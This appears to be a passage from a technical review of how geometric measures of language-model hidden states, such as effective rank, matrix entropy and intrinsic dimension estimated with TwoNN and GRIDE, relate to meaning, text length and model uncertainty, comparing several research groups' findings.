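# What Geometric Properties of Hidden States Actually Track in Language Models

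## Hidden states and how their geometry is measured

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into small pieces, turns each piece into a long list of numbers, and revises those lists many times before it picks the next piece. These lists are its hidden states. A list of 4,096 numbers gives the position of a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the hidden states of a text form a cloud of points. The cloud may fill the space evenly or bunch into a narrow cone, and it may be thick in every direction or thin like a sheet. Researchers summarize its shape with single numbers, partly because they are curious about how the models work and partly because they can calculate these numbers without labeling data or waiting for the model's answer.

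Researchers disagree about what these measurements track. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found that the dimension of the cloud peaks in the layers where models first build an abstract representation of their input, which ties the shape to meaning. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found that dimension rises with the model's uncertainty about the next word. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models under varied settings and concluded that geometry mainly reflects training choices such as batch size. Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Metrics and LLMs*, stress-tested eight measures and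 traced much of the signal in several of them to text length. These groups used different measures on different clouds, so their results are less directly comparable than the shared vocabulary suggests.

### From text to hidden states

Tokens are pieces of text, such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. A lookup table gives each token a starting vector, which a stack of layers then changes step by step. Viswanathan and colleagues examined four models released between 2022 and 2024, each with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

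A layer updates each token's vector in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) step uses a small neural network to transform each token's vector separately. Each step computes a change and adds it to the existing vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and a token's hidden state at a given layer is its value after both additions. In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's hidden state depends only on that token, while the last token's can depend on the entire text.

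The model multiplies the final layer's hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, that token's surprisal is −ln p. For example, surprisal is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

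Some papers on "geometry" measure something other than hidden states in this sense. Yusupov and colleagues take their vectors from inside the MLP step, before the addition to the residual stream, and then average each measure over all layers. Kulkarni and colleagues mostly measure the unembedding matrix, whose weights don't depend on the input text. They also measured last-layer hidden states and found little correlation between the two, so "the effective rank of the model" is ambiguous unless we know which matrix it refers to.

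### Three point clouds

A model with 32 layers and hidden-state vectors of 4,096 numbers produces about 134 million numbers for a text of 1,024 tokens, so anyone measuring the geometry of hidden states first has to choose which of these numbers to use.

One choice is the prompt-level cloud, which consists of the hidden states of all the tokens in one text at one layer. It shows how the tokens of that text differ from each other. Viswanathan and colleagues built 2,244 such clouds per layer, one for each text in their sample, and cut every text to 1,024 tokens so that all the clouds had the same number of points.

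In the dataset-level cloud, each point is the hidden state of one text's last token at one layer. Cheng and colleagues chose the last token because it is the only one that can carry information about the whole sequence and the only one used to predict the next token. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections of text and measured them in batches of 10,000. In one variant, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, average the vectors of all tokens in a text to get its point. Both versions show how texts differ from each other but omit the spread of tokens within each text.

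A trajectory is the sequence of hidden states at one layer for successive generated tokens, in the order the model produced them. Its steps and turns depend on that order, whereas the cosine similarities, singular values and neighbour distances of a prompt-level cloud stay the same when its points are reordered. Skean and colleagues use one order-dependent measure, curvature, on the tokens of a prompt read in sequence, and it applies equally to generated text. Curvature is the average angle between consecutive steps, where a step is the change in hidden state from one token to the next. A straight path has curvature zero, and a path that turns a right angle at every token has curvature π/2.

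The choice of cloud can reverse a result. Viswanathan and colleagues cut texts into smaller and smaller blocks, shuffled the blocks, and found that the intrinsic dimension of the prompt-level cloud rose with more shuffling. Cheng and colleagues shuffled whole collections of text, drew their sequences from the scrambled version, and found that the intrinsic dimension of the dataset-level cloud fell in the middle layers. The two experiments also differed in sequence length and shuffling method, but the results still went in opposite directions when Viswanathan and colleagues ran a simplified version of the dataset-level experiment on their own 2,244 texts, with the same model they had used for the prompt-level one (Llama 3 8B). The two results are compatible because scrambling can make the tokens within a text less alike while leaving scrambled texts with fewer ways to differ from one another.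 The claim that intrinsic dimension falls when text loses its meaning therefore can't be judged true or false without specifying the cloud. Typical values also differ between the two clouds, and Viswanathan and colleagues put them at around 10 for prompt-level clouds and around 40 for dataset-level ones.

### Counting directions: cosine similarity, effective rank, matrix entropy

The simplest measure asks whether the vectors point the same way. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Averaging over all pairs of n vectors, as Kulkarni and colleagues define it, gives

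A = 1/(n² − n) · Σ (xᵢ · xⱼ) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖), summed over all i ≠ j.

Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so evenly spread hidden states have an A close to 0. A clearly positive value is the usual sign of anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions.

Yusupov and colleagues use a closely related measure, the resultant length R, which is the length of the average vector after every vector is scaled to length 1. For n tokens, R² = A + (1 − A)/n, so R and A carry the same information for a text of a thousand tokens. R is inflated for short texts. Perfectly uncorrelated directions give R = 0.2 with 25 tokens and 0.03 with 1,000, so R can change with text length even when the directions are no more aligned.

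Average cosine similarity can detect a common direction, but counting how many directions the hidden states extend along requires singular values. The hidden states are stacked into a matrix X with one row per token (or per text) and one column per coordinate. Singular value decomposition finds the direction along which the hidden states extend furthest in total, then the direction perpendicular to it along which they extend furthest, and so on. Each direction's singular value σ measures how far they extend along it. The ordinary rank of X is the number of singular values above zero, which is uninformative on real data because even slight noise makes every singular value positive.

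In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli (2007) proposed a soft count of a matrix's dimensions for use in signal processing. The method divides each singular value by the sum of all the singular values, computes the entropy of the resulting shares, and takes the exponential of that entropy.

pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Suppose the singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1. They sum to 13, so the shares are 0.77 and three times 0.077. The entropy is 0.20 + 3 × 0.197 = 0.79, and its exponential, the effective rank, is about 2.2. The value is well below 4 because the cloud extends much further in one of its four directions than in the others. Four equal singular values have an entropy of ln 4 and an effective rank of exactly 4. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. A text of 50 tokens therefore cannot have an effective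 rank above 50, whatever its content, which is one way text length affects these measurements.

Matrix entropy starts from a different matrix. Skean and colleagues take the inner products between all pairs of hidden states, K = XXᵀ, and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues after dividing them by their sum:

S = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, with qᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

(They define a family of entropies with an adjustable parameter but mostly use this one.) The formula looks like Roy and Vetterli's without the exponential, but it uses the eigenvalues of K, which are the squares of the singular values of X. Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) state this relation explicitly in *Surfing the Activation Wave*. Squaring makes large shares larger. For example, the singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 become 100, 1, 1, 1, so the largest share rises from 0.77 to 0.97 and the exponential of the entropy drops from 2.2 to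 about 1.2. Some papers use the squared version and still call the result effective rank.

| Singular values | Effective rank (plain values) | Exponential of matrix entropy (squared values) | Largest squared share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.97 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |

Yusupov and colleagues call the quantity in the last column maximum explainable variance and count it, like the resultant length, as a measure of anisotropy.

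Squaring never makes the shares more even, so the exponential of matrix entropy never exceeds the effective rank. Skean and colleagues state the reverse as a theorem, that the effective rank never exceeds the exponential of matrix entropy. The second row of the table is a counterexample under Roy and Vetterli's definition of effective rank, which Skean and colleagues cite, because the effective rank there is 2.2 and the exponential of matrix entropy is 1.2. The error doesn't affect their entropy measurements, but it would mislead anyone who used the theorem to convert one paper's numbers into another's.

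Matrix entropy can be very low in current models. Goel and colleagues computed it layer by layer to choose which hidden states to pass to a small helper model that drafts tokens for a large one. In Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, they report 0.469 at layer 28 and 0.044 at the last layer, so nearly all the squared length at the last layer lies along a single direction. The exact values depend on their preprocessing, which discarded positions where the model was confident of its next token and averaged the rest in groups.

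None of these formulas subtracts the average hidden state first, which matters when comparing papers. If all hidden states share a common offset, the offset counts as a direction, and it can easily be the largest one.

### Intrinsic dimension and the TwoNN estimator

Singular values measure how a cloud of points spreads along straight directions, so they can overstate the dimension of a curved shape. Points on a circle lie on a one-dimensional curve, but their effective rank is 2 because a circle spans a plane. A curve that winds through a hundred perpendicular directions can have an effective rank near 100. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the cloud varies near each point, and it is meant to be 1 for both curves.

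The most common way to estimate intrinsic dimension uses only the distances between neighbouring points. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method as TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours".

Pick a point, and let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Assume that around this point the data lie scattered at random, with constant density, on a surface of unknown dimension d. A ball of radius r on such a surface has a volume proportional to rᵈ. Now let the ball grow from the point outwards. The volume it sweeps before it meets the first neighbour is v₁ ∝ r₁ᵈ, and the further volume it sweeps before it meets the second is v₂ ∝ r₂ᵈ − r₁ᵈ. Because the points are scattered at random, these volumes behave like waiting times for a bus without a timetable: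 they are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, whose rate is the density. For two such quantities,

P(v₂/v₁ > t) = 1/(1 + t).

The purpose of using a ratio is to cancel out the density. Both volumes are small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, but their ratio has the same distribution everywhere.

Write μ = r₂/r₁ for the ratio of distances. Then v₂/v₁ = μᵈ − 1, and substituting this into the formula gives

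P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ for m ≥ 1.

This is a Pareto law with exponent d, so ln μ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, P(ln μ > s) = e⁻ᵈˢ. The dimension can therefore be estimated by averaging ln(r₂/r₁) over all points and taking the reciprocal. A mean log ratio of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2, and a mean of 0.1 gives 10. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, give a short proof along these lines and replace n/Σ ln μᵢ with (n − 1)/Σ ln μᵢ, which removes the estimate's bias under ideal conditions. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) includes a shortcut that uses only the median ratio. Half of all ratios should lie below 2^(1/d), so d = ln 2 / ln(median μ).

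The distances from a point to its two nearest neighbours can reveal the dimension because, in high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. A ball centred on the point that reaches the first neighbour therefore has to grow only slightly to reach the second. On a two-dimensional surface, the second neighbour is on average twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions it is 11% farther, and in forty less than 3%. Estimates of high dimensions thus depend on very small differences, and they tend to be too low when the number of points is limited.

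Facco and colleagues originally fitted a straight line to the distribution of ratios instead of averaging their logarithms. This gave an estimate of 14.09 for 2,500 points from a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. No method based on singular values would give 2 for the rolled sheet. For a 20-dimensional cloud with a few extreme outliers, the estimate was only 6.05, because isolated points have huge ratios that pull the fitted line down. Dropping the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised that estimate to 22.16 and barely changed the other two. Most later work drops the largest ratios in a similar way or averages the logarithms instead of fitting a line.

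### Neighbourhood scale and GRIDE

TwoNN assumes constant density only out to each point's second-nearest neighbour, which is a weak assumption. However, it estimates dimension at the smallest distances in the data, where noise dominates. Adding data points brings nearest neighbours closer together, so TwoNN measures at an even smaller scale. This can change the estimate, just as a sheet of paper seems two-dimensional in the hand but three-dimensional under a microscope.

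Facco and colleagues dealt with this by throwing points away at random until the neighbours were far enough apart. The generalised ratios estimator, GRIDE, achieves the same without discarding anything. It replaces the first and second neighbours with more distant ones, by convention with one twice as far down the list as the other. Let k be the neighbourhood scale, the number of nearest neighbours the estimate takes into account, and h half of k. The ratio is then μ = r(k)/r(h), and its density is

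f(μ) = d (μᵈ − 1)^(h − 1) / ( B(h, h) · μ^(d(2h − 1) + 1) ),

where B is the beta function, here only a normalising constant. With k = 2 the formula collapses to the Pareto law of TwoNN. For larger k no closed formula for d exists, and a computer searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most probable. (Cheng and colleagues label the scale by the nearer neighbour, so their k is half of this one.)

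*The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the difference on 5,000 points along a noisy spiral in three dimensions. A single variable generates the spiral, so the true dimension is 1. TwoNN returns 2.99, the dimension of the noise. GRIDE's estimate falls from 3.01 at k = 4 to 2.70 at k = 200, 1.56 at k = 500 and 1.00 at k = 1,500. The older remedy, thinning the data, gives 1.7 with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 4.4 when five points are left.

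At k = 200, GRIDE's interval runs from 2.69 to 2.71, yet the estimate is wrong by a factor of almost three. The interval accounts only for sampling variation, so a narrow error bar on an intrinsic dimension doesn't show whether k suits the data.

A larger scale can also raise the estimate. *DADApy*, a paper presenting a Python package for this kind of analysis, describes a spiral that is one-dimensional at short range and two-dimensional at long range, where the neighbourhood includes several windings. The accepted practice is to compute the estimate at many scales and look for a range where it stays level. Cheng and colleagues did this for every combination of model, text collection and layer, choosing the range by eye. Viswanathan and colleagues, who had 1,024 points per cloud, chose k = 4 after checking the scales for one text. An intrinsic dimension therefore describes a cloud at a particular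 scale. Short texts severely limit the choice of scale, since a text of 200 tokens is too small for a neighbourhood of 1,500.

### Five tests for a measure

People who oversee AI systems would want a number that they can compute while a model is running and that changes with something they care about, such as whether an answer is false or a prompt is malicious. They would also want it not to change with irrelevant things, and to mean the same thing on texts and models they didn't have when they set the alarm threshold.

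Almost any measure correlates with something, so a correlation alone is little reason to trust a measure. Yusupov and colleagues check whether each measure responds to the text or to the model used to compute it, whether it adds information beyond ordinary text statistics, and whether it agrees with established external measures. They also control for length throughout. With a check on new data, that makes five tests.

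1. The measure needs a named target. "Meaning" and "quality" are too loose to fail. Yusupov and colleagues compared their measures with five specific properties of text, among them variety of vocabulary and how well a ZIP program compresses it. Most correlations came out weaker than 0.3, and the clearest, about 0.54, linked two estimators of intrinsic dimension to variety of vocabulary. For a detector the target is a label, such as true or false, and the usual score is the AUROC: the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing.

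2. The relationship has to survive length control. One can predict the measure from text length and keep only the remainder, as Yusupov and colleagues do, or compare only texts of equal length, as Viswanathan and colleagues do by cutting all of theirs to 1,024 tokens. Equal lengths are the safer method, because the usual prediction is a straight line and leaves any curved effect of length in place.

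3. The measure should add something to simple baselines. Yusupov and colleagues trained a classifier to say which of six models had written a text. With eight geometric measures and ordinary text statistics together it was right 78% of the time, against 17% for guessing. The text statistics alone reached 69%, so geometry can claim nine points of that result.

4. The result has to transfer to new data. A classifier that learns from attacks collected on one website and harmless texts collected on another may do well by telling the websites apart, and holding back a fifth of the same data for testing will not expose it. Training on one collection and testing on a different one might. Viswanathan and colleagues ran that check across three collections of malicious prompts.

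5. The finding should be stable across models and estimators. Viswanathan and colleagues repeated their main measurements with two other estimators of intrinsic dimension and found the same pattern, though they caution that absolute values vary with the estimator and the scale. Models are the harder case. When Yusupov and colleagues passed the same human-written passages through three different models, the choice of model accounted for 88 to 97% of the variation in the measures, and the passages for very little of it. An alarm threshold set on one model is then close to meaningless on another, and at best the ranking of texts within a single model carries over.

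## The case that intrinsic dimension reflects meaning

Researchers who tie intrinsic dimension to meaning think a language model processes text in two stages. The early and middle layers extract information about what the text says, such as whether it is grammatical, who did what, and whether the words make sense together. The later layers use this information to predict the next token. Each independent feature that a layer extracts gives the hidden states one more way to differ. A layer that distinguishes texts by topic, tense and clause structure should therefore have a higher intrinsic dimension than one that records little more than the last word. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, call this property feature richness.

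The claim is about clouds of hidden states from whole datasets, and it mostly concerns what different layers do, not whether one text means more than another. Much of the evidence comes from one group of collaborators around Emily Cheng, Marco Baroni and Alessandro Laio, so agreement between their papers is weaker evidence than independent replication would be.

### The abstraction phase

Cheng and colleagues measured five open models (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral) with between 6.5 and 8 billion parameters. They used texts from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a mixture of books, web text and code. For each source, they used GRIDE to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the last-token hidden states at each layer.

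The estimates of intrinsic dimension were on the order of ten, far below the width of 4,096. In four of the models, the dimension began to rise at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen back by layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Cheng and colleagues call these layers the high-dimensional abstraction phase. They do not explain a second, usually lower peak that all five models had near the output.

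The dimension stayed low in every layer on the shuffled collections, which keep every token's frequency but lose grammar and meaning. Viswanathan and colleagues found the reverse for single prompts. Untrained models had no peak. In copies of Pythia saved during training, the dimension grew and the peak became sharper as training progressed.

All the sequences had 20 tokens, so text length can't account for these differences. Sequences of 128 tokens gave similar results in the two models that Cheng and colleagues rechecked. The architecture is the same before and after training, so it can't produce the peak on its own either. Shuffled text is also unlike anything the models saw in training, and they may fail to process it, which weakens the shuffling result as evidence for meaning.

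### Information imbalance

A rise in dimension doesn't reveal what the extra dimensions contain. Cheng and colleagues approached this by checking whether texts that are neighbours in one layer are also neighbours in another. Take N texts and two sets of hidden states for them, A and B. For each text, find its nearest neighbour in A, then rank all the other texts by their distance from it in B and note where that neighbour comes. The information imbalance is the average of these ranks, rescaled:

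Δ(A → B) = (2/N) · (average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A)

If neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, Δ is close to 0. If the two spaces are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. Cheng and colleagues treat values up to 0.1 as low. This is fairly generous, because with 10,000 texts, a value of 0.1 means that the nearest neighbour in A is on average only the 500th nearest in B.

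The measure can give different results depending on which of two representations is used to predict the other. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the parabola y = x². Points with nearly the same x have nearly the same y, but points with the same y can have x values of opposite sign, so neighbours in x predict neighbours in y better than the reverse. Most measures of similarity between hidden states are symmetric and can't capture this difference.

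At the dimension peak, the imbalance towards the first layer was high, meaning that texts close together at the peak had been far apart at the first layer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model has by then replaced surface information with something more abstract. Peak layers also predicted fewer of the layers after them than the neighbouring layers on either side did. However, peak layers from different models predicted each other well. The hidden states of Pythia and OPT, which had the highest dimensions, predicted those of the other models better than the reverse. Some layers outside the peaks also matched across models, so a match doesn't prove that a layer belongs to the abstraction phase.

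It is less clear how much surface information is gone by the peak. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) gave Qwen3-8B sets of 10,000 passages that all ended in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. For each passage, they checked as many of its nearest neighbours as there were other passages ending in the same noun. In the early and middle layers, almost all of these neighbours ended in that noun. The last word therefore still largely determines which passages are close together, even in layers that supposedly encode abstract content.

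What an intrinsic dimension estimate measures depends on the size of the neighbourhood. A small neighbourhood contains a single word in many contexts, while a large one includes different words. Osman and colleagues found that nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions in ordinary text, but their sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they restricted both groups to 25 words with 400 passages each, prepositions had the higher dimension. The first result may therefore reflect the number of different nouns in the sample rather than their richer meaning.

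The peak in the middle layers still appeared with few nouns and with many, and at neighbourhood scales from 16 to 512. A second, sharper peak in the late layers appeared only when the neighbourhood was just large enough to include points from other words' clusters, and Osman and colleagues consider it an artefact. They also cite Rickmer Schulte and David Rügamer, who found that common estimators don't track the true dimension of hidden states, so it is safest to speak of a peak in the estimated dimension.

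### Reading meaning from the peak layers

Researchers can test what a layer contains more directly by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict properties of a text from its hidden state. Cheng and colleagues used two tasks about surface form, which were to predict the sentence's length and which of 1,000 listed words it contains. Three other tasks required some information about grammar or meaning. The probe had to detect whether someone had swapped two adjacent words, reversed the order of two clauses, or replaced a noun or verb at random, as in "The people needed a sense of chalk and tranquility".

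Accuracy on the surface questions fell as the dimension rose. Accuracy on the other three reached or approached its maximum within the peak. OPT is the most informative case because its peak came about ten layers later than the other models', and both changes in accuracy came later too. If the changes reflected only depth in the network, they should have occurred at about the same depth in OPT as in the other models. Probes trained on scrambled labels did no better than chance, so the probes weren't just memorizing. The evidence is more limited than it could be, since Cheng and colleagues dropped five more questions from the same test set. Three were too easy at every layer, and two gave results they found hard to interpret.

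They then tried two practical tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative and online comments as toxic or harmless. On both tasks, a linear classifier's accuracy levelled off within the peak.

After the peak, accuracy on the grammar and sense questions stayed roughly level while the dimension fell. The peak therefore marks where this information first becomes readable. Dimension can't measure how much of it a layer holds, because later layers hold about as much at a lower dimension.

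Cheng and colleagues also asked whether the peak in intrinsic dimension differs in better models. They compared 15 combinations of model and text collection, measuring quality by average surprisal, which is lower when prediction is better. Earlier peaks went with lower surprisal (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01). Higher peaks did too, but only weakly (−0.46, p = 0.09). Their explanation is that a model that finishes its analysis early has more layers left to refine its prediction. But the 15 points come from only five models, so these p-values overstate the evidence.

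### Meaning in the valley

In an earlier paper, *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) looked mainly at models of proteins and images, which have the same basic architecture as language models. They also found an early peak in dimension, but the most meaningful hidden states came after the peak, where the dimension was low.

Valeriani and colleagues tested for meaning by counting how many of each data point's nearest neighbours had the same label. In ESM-2, a family of protein models, the intrinsic dimension rose to a peak of between 20 and 32, depending on model size, then fell to between 5 and 7. In the layers where it was low, about 80% of a protein's neighbours were its distant evolutionary relatives, compared with about 40% at the last layer. In an image model, the proportion of neighbours labelled as showing the same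 thing was also highest near a local minimum of the dimension. Valeriani and colleagues recommend using such minima to pick the best layers for other tasks, since finding them requires no labels. Their evidence on language was preliminary. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, sentences with the same sentiment clustered best at the first of two minima.

Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens and looked for meaning with nearest neighbours, whereas Cheng and colleagues used the last token's vector and trained probes. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these differences may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies.

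The result could depend heavily on the choice of test. Suppose a layer records thirty independent features of a film review, one of which is its sentiment. Two reviews with the same sentiment may differ in most of the other features and so lie far apart, which gives a poor neighbour score. A trained probe can still isolate the sentiment. If later layers then discard most of the other features, the neighbour score improves even though those layers add no information about sentiment. On this interpretation, both groups are right, because information about meaning becomes available at the peak and comes to dominate the distances in the valley. Probe accuracy stays high after the peak, which fits this account.

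The choice of token also matters. Acevedo and colleagues fed English sentences and their translations to the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 and computed the information imbalance between the two sets of hidden states. The two sets predicted each other best in the central layers, and clearly better when the researchers averaged over many tokens than when they used only the last. A dataset-level cloud of last-token hidden states therefore misses some of the information about a sentence that the model's hidden states contain.

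Evidence from brain recordings is mixed on where meaning is concentrated. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello found that the layers whose hidden states best predicted people's brain activity during spoken stories were usually within one layer of the peak in intrinsic dimension. For image captions, *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) instead reports that the most predictive layers come after the high-dimensional phase.

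### Separate linguistic phenomena

If dimension reflects linguistic analysis, sentences that need more analysis should have a higher dimension even when they contain almost the same words. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* by comparing three pairs of sentence types on six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2.

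| Simpler type | Harder type | Where the harder type had the higher dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses joined by "and" | Clauses nested with "that" | From around the peak onwards |
| Relative clause at the end of the sentence | Relative clause in the middle | Mostly before the peak |
| "Who" can refer to only one person | "Who" can refer to either of two people | In most layers, by a small margin |

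The first pair fits the theory best. "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" describes two separate events, while replacing "and" with "that" makes the second clause the content of the first. In most models, the gap in dimension between the two versions appeared at or just before the peak, where models should analyze structure according to the theory. The gap was clear for sentences with four clauses, weaker for three, and slight or absent for two.

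In five of the six models, information imbalance showed a matching asymmetry, with hidden states of the nested sentences predicting those of the "and" sentences better than the reverse. This makes sense if a nested sentence conveys roughly what the "and" sentence does and also specifies what the blacksmith is babbling. Baroni and colleagues then removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next token. In four models, removing layers around the peak was especially disruptive for nested sentences. The other two pairs showed no such effect.

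The model's uncertainty could also explain the differences in dimension, since the harder type in each pair had higher average surprisal in every model. The second pair partly counters this explanation. Sentences with the relative clause in the middle were more surprising, yet after the peak their dimension was no higher than the other type's, and in four models it was lower. Baroni and colleagues suspect that this is because the other type ends inside a nested clause, where they measured the last token.

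Comparing sentences of unequal length would have been misleading here because the maximum dimension largely followed length. It was highest for ordinary 100-word passages, lower for the 18-word sentences of the first pair, and lowest for the two shorter types. So even if intrinsic dimension reflects meaning, a high dimension can be a sign of rich content only when the texts are equally long.

### The height of the peak in different models

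If the dimension counts features of language, widening the hidden states should not by itself raise it. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) measured six older models from three families, with widths from 768 to 2,048, and their TwoNN peaks all fell between 19.2 and 22.1. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) found that the dimension did not depend on width in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The number of straight directions needed to capture 99% of the variance, however, grew in proportion to the width.

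The method may partly explain why the peak is nearly constant. Mabrok pooled about 1,800 hidden states from all positions in a set of Wikipedia passages, and TwoNN tends to underestimate high dimensions when there are few points, which would push different models towards similar values. Even so, the larger model had a slightly higher peak in each of the three families. Cheng and colleagues found that the peak grew with model size in Pythia, especially between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Valeriani and colleagues found the same in protein models. Width doesn't determine the peak dimension, but there is no good evidence that the peak is about 20 in all models.

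### Predictions that set this view apart

If intrinsic dimension reflects meaning rather than length, it should depend on how many things can vary independently in texts of equal length. Lee and colleagues tested this with artificial 17-word sentences that had 12 slots for words, each with 50 options. In one dataset they filled every slot independently. In others they tied neighbouring slots together in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three independent choices. Length and word frequencies stayed the same. In all the fully trained models, the dimension was higher when there were more independent choices.

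The gap between the estimates for the datasets with twelve and three choices settled at around 25, more than the number of slots, so the estimate was not a literal count of these choices. Uncertainty could still be the cause, since independent choices also make the next word harder to guess.

Shuffling the words in a sentence disrupts its meaning and makes the next word harder to guess, so the intrinsic dimension of these clouds should fall if it reflects meaning and rise if it reflects uncertainty. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, the intrinsic dimension collapsed. The number of straight directions rose instead, and in most models it closely followed how poorly the text compressed. The collapse first appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, at about the same point as a sharp improvement on language tasks. We would expect this timing if the models had to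 learn to extract meaning before its absence could affect the dimension.

The meaning view also predicts a peak in the middle of the network. Hidden states get steadily better at predicting the next token up to the last layer, so if dimension followed predictive ability, we wouldn't expect it to peak halfway. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello compared dimension with surprisal, which measures how poorly a layer predicts the next token, as explanations of how well each layer predicts brain activity. They used scans of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of stories, and electrode recordings from nine people who had heard a 30-minute podcast. For the scans, a layer whose dimension was one standard deviation higher predicted brain activity 0.63 standard deviations better, while surprisal made no difference once they had accounted for dimension. For the electrodes, the effect of dimension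 was about four times that of surprisal.

This study averages surprisal over many texts at each layer, so its result counts against prediction as the cause of the peak but doesn't show whether texts that leave a model uncertain have a higher dimension.

The same researchers also tested whether high dimension alone is enough to predict brain activity. They gave each word a random vector and transformed these vectors into features with a higher intrinsic dimension than the models' hidden states. With these features, the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity levelled off at about 0.04, whereas the best layers of the trained models exceeded 0.1. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language. A high estimate can thus point to meaning in a trained model reading ordinary text, but random features can also produce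 one.

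## The case that intrinsic dimension reflects the model's uncertainty

If intrinsic dimension reflects uncertainty, the hidden states of a text that is hard for a model to predict should have a higher dimension than those of an easy one. Testing this requires comparing many texts at the same layer, as Viswanathan and colleagues did with prompt-level point clouds.

On this view, a prompt's intrinsic dimension depends on how many continuations are plausible at each point in the text. Nearly all the probability goes to one token after "The capital of France is", but hundreds of tokens are plausible after "She opened the door and saw", and the model can divide the probability among them in many ways. The hidden states determine these probabilities, so a text full of open-ended passages should need hidden states that vary in more independent directions. If so, the intrinsic dimension of a prompt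 would indicate how uncertain the model is before it writes anything. Viswanathan and colleagues went on to use intrinsic dimension to flag malicious prompts.

### Surprisal across 2,244 texts

For each of 2,244 texts from the Pile, Viswanathan and colleagues averaged the surprisal of all the tokens and estimated the intrinsic dimension at every layer, using GRIDE with k = 4. At each layer, they correlated average surprisal with the logarithm of the dimension. The correlation was positive from the early layers onwards in all four models (Llama 3, Mistral, Pythia and OPT). For OPT, they report rank correlations of 0.69 with TwoNN and 0.73 with GRIDE at k = 8, so the ranking of texts by dimension accounts for about half of the variation in their ranking by surprisal.

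Every text had exactly 1,024 tokens, so differences in length can't explain the correlation, but differences in the kind of text might. The correlation pools texts from all 22 sources in the Pile. If code is both easy to predict and low in dimension, while fiction is neither, a correlation would appear even if surprisal and dimension were unrelated within each kind. Measuring the correlation within each source would show whether the two are related apart from these differences.

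### From hidden states to entropy

Viswanathan and colleagues explain the correlation in three steps that lead from the last layer to surprisal.

1. Last layer to logits. The unembedding matrix is a linear map, and a linear map that doesn't collapse any direction leaves the dimension of a surface unchanged. It does stretch distances, which the estimators depend on, so the estimates need not match exactly. Across texts, the log dimension of the last layer and that of the logits had a correlation of 0.98.

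2. Logits to entropy. The entropy of a prediction is −Σ p ln p, summed over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, 0.69 when two tokens share it equally and 2.3 when ten do. In Llama, the log dimension of the logits had a correlation of 0.6 with the average entropy of a text's predictions.

3. Entropy to surprisal. Entropy is the surprisal a model should expect on average if its probabilities are accurate. Over 1,024 tokens, the average entropy and the average surprisal in Llama were nearly equal.

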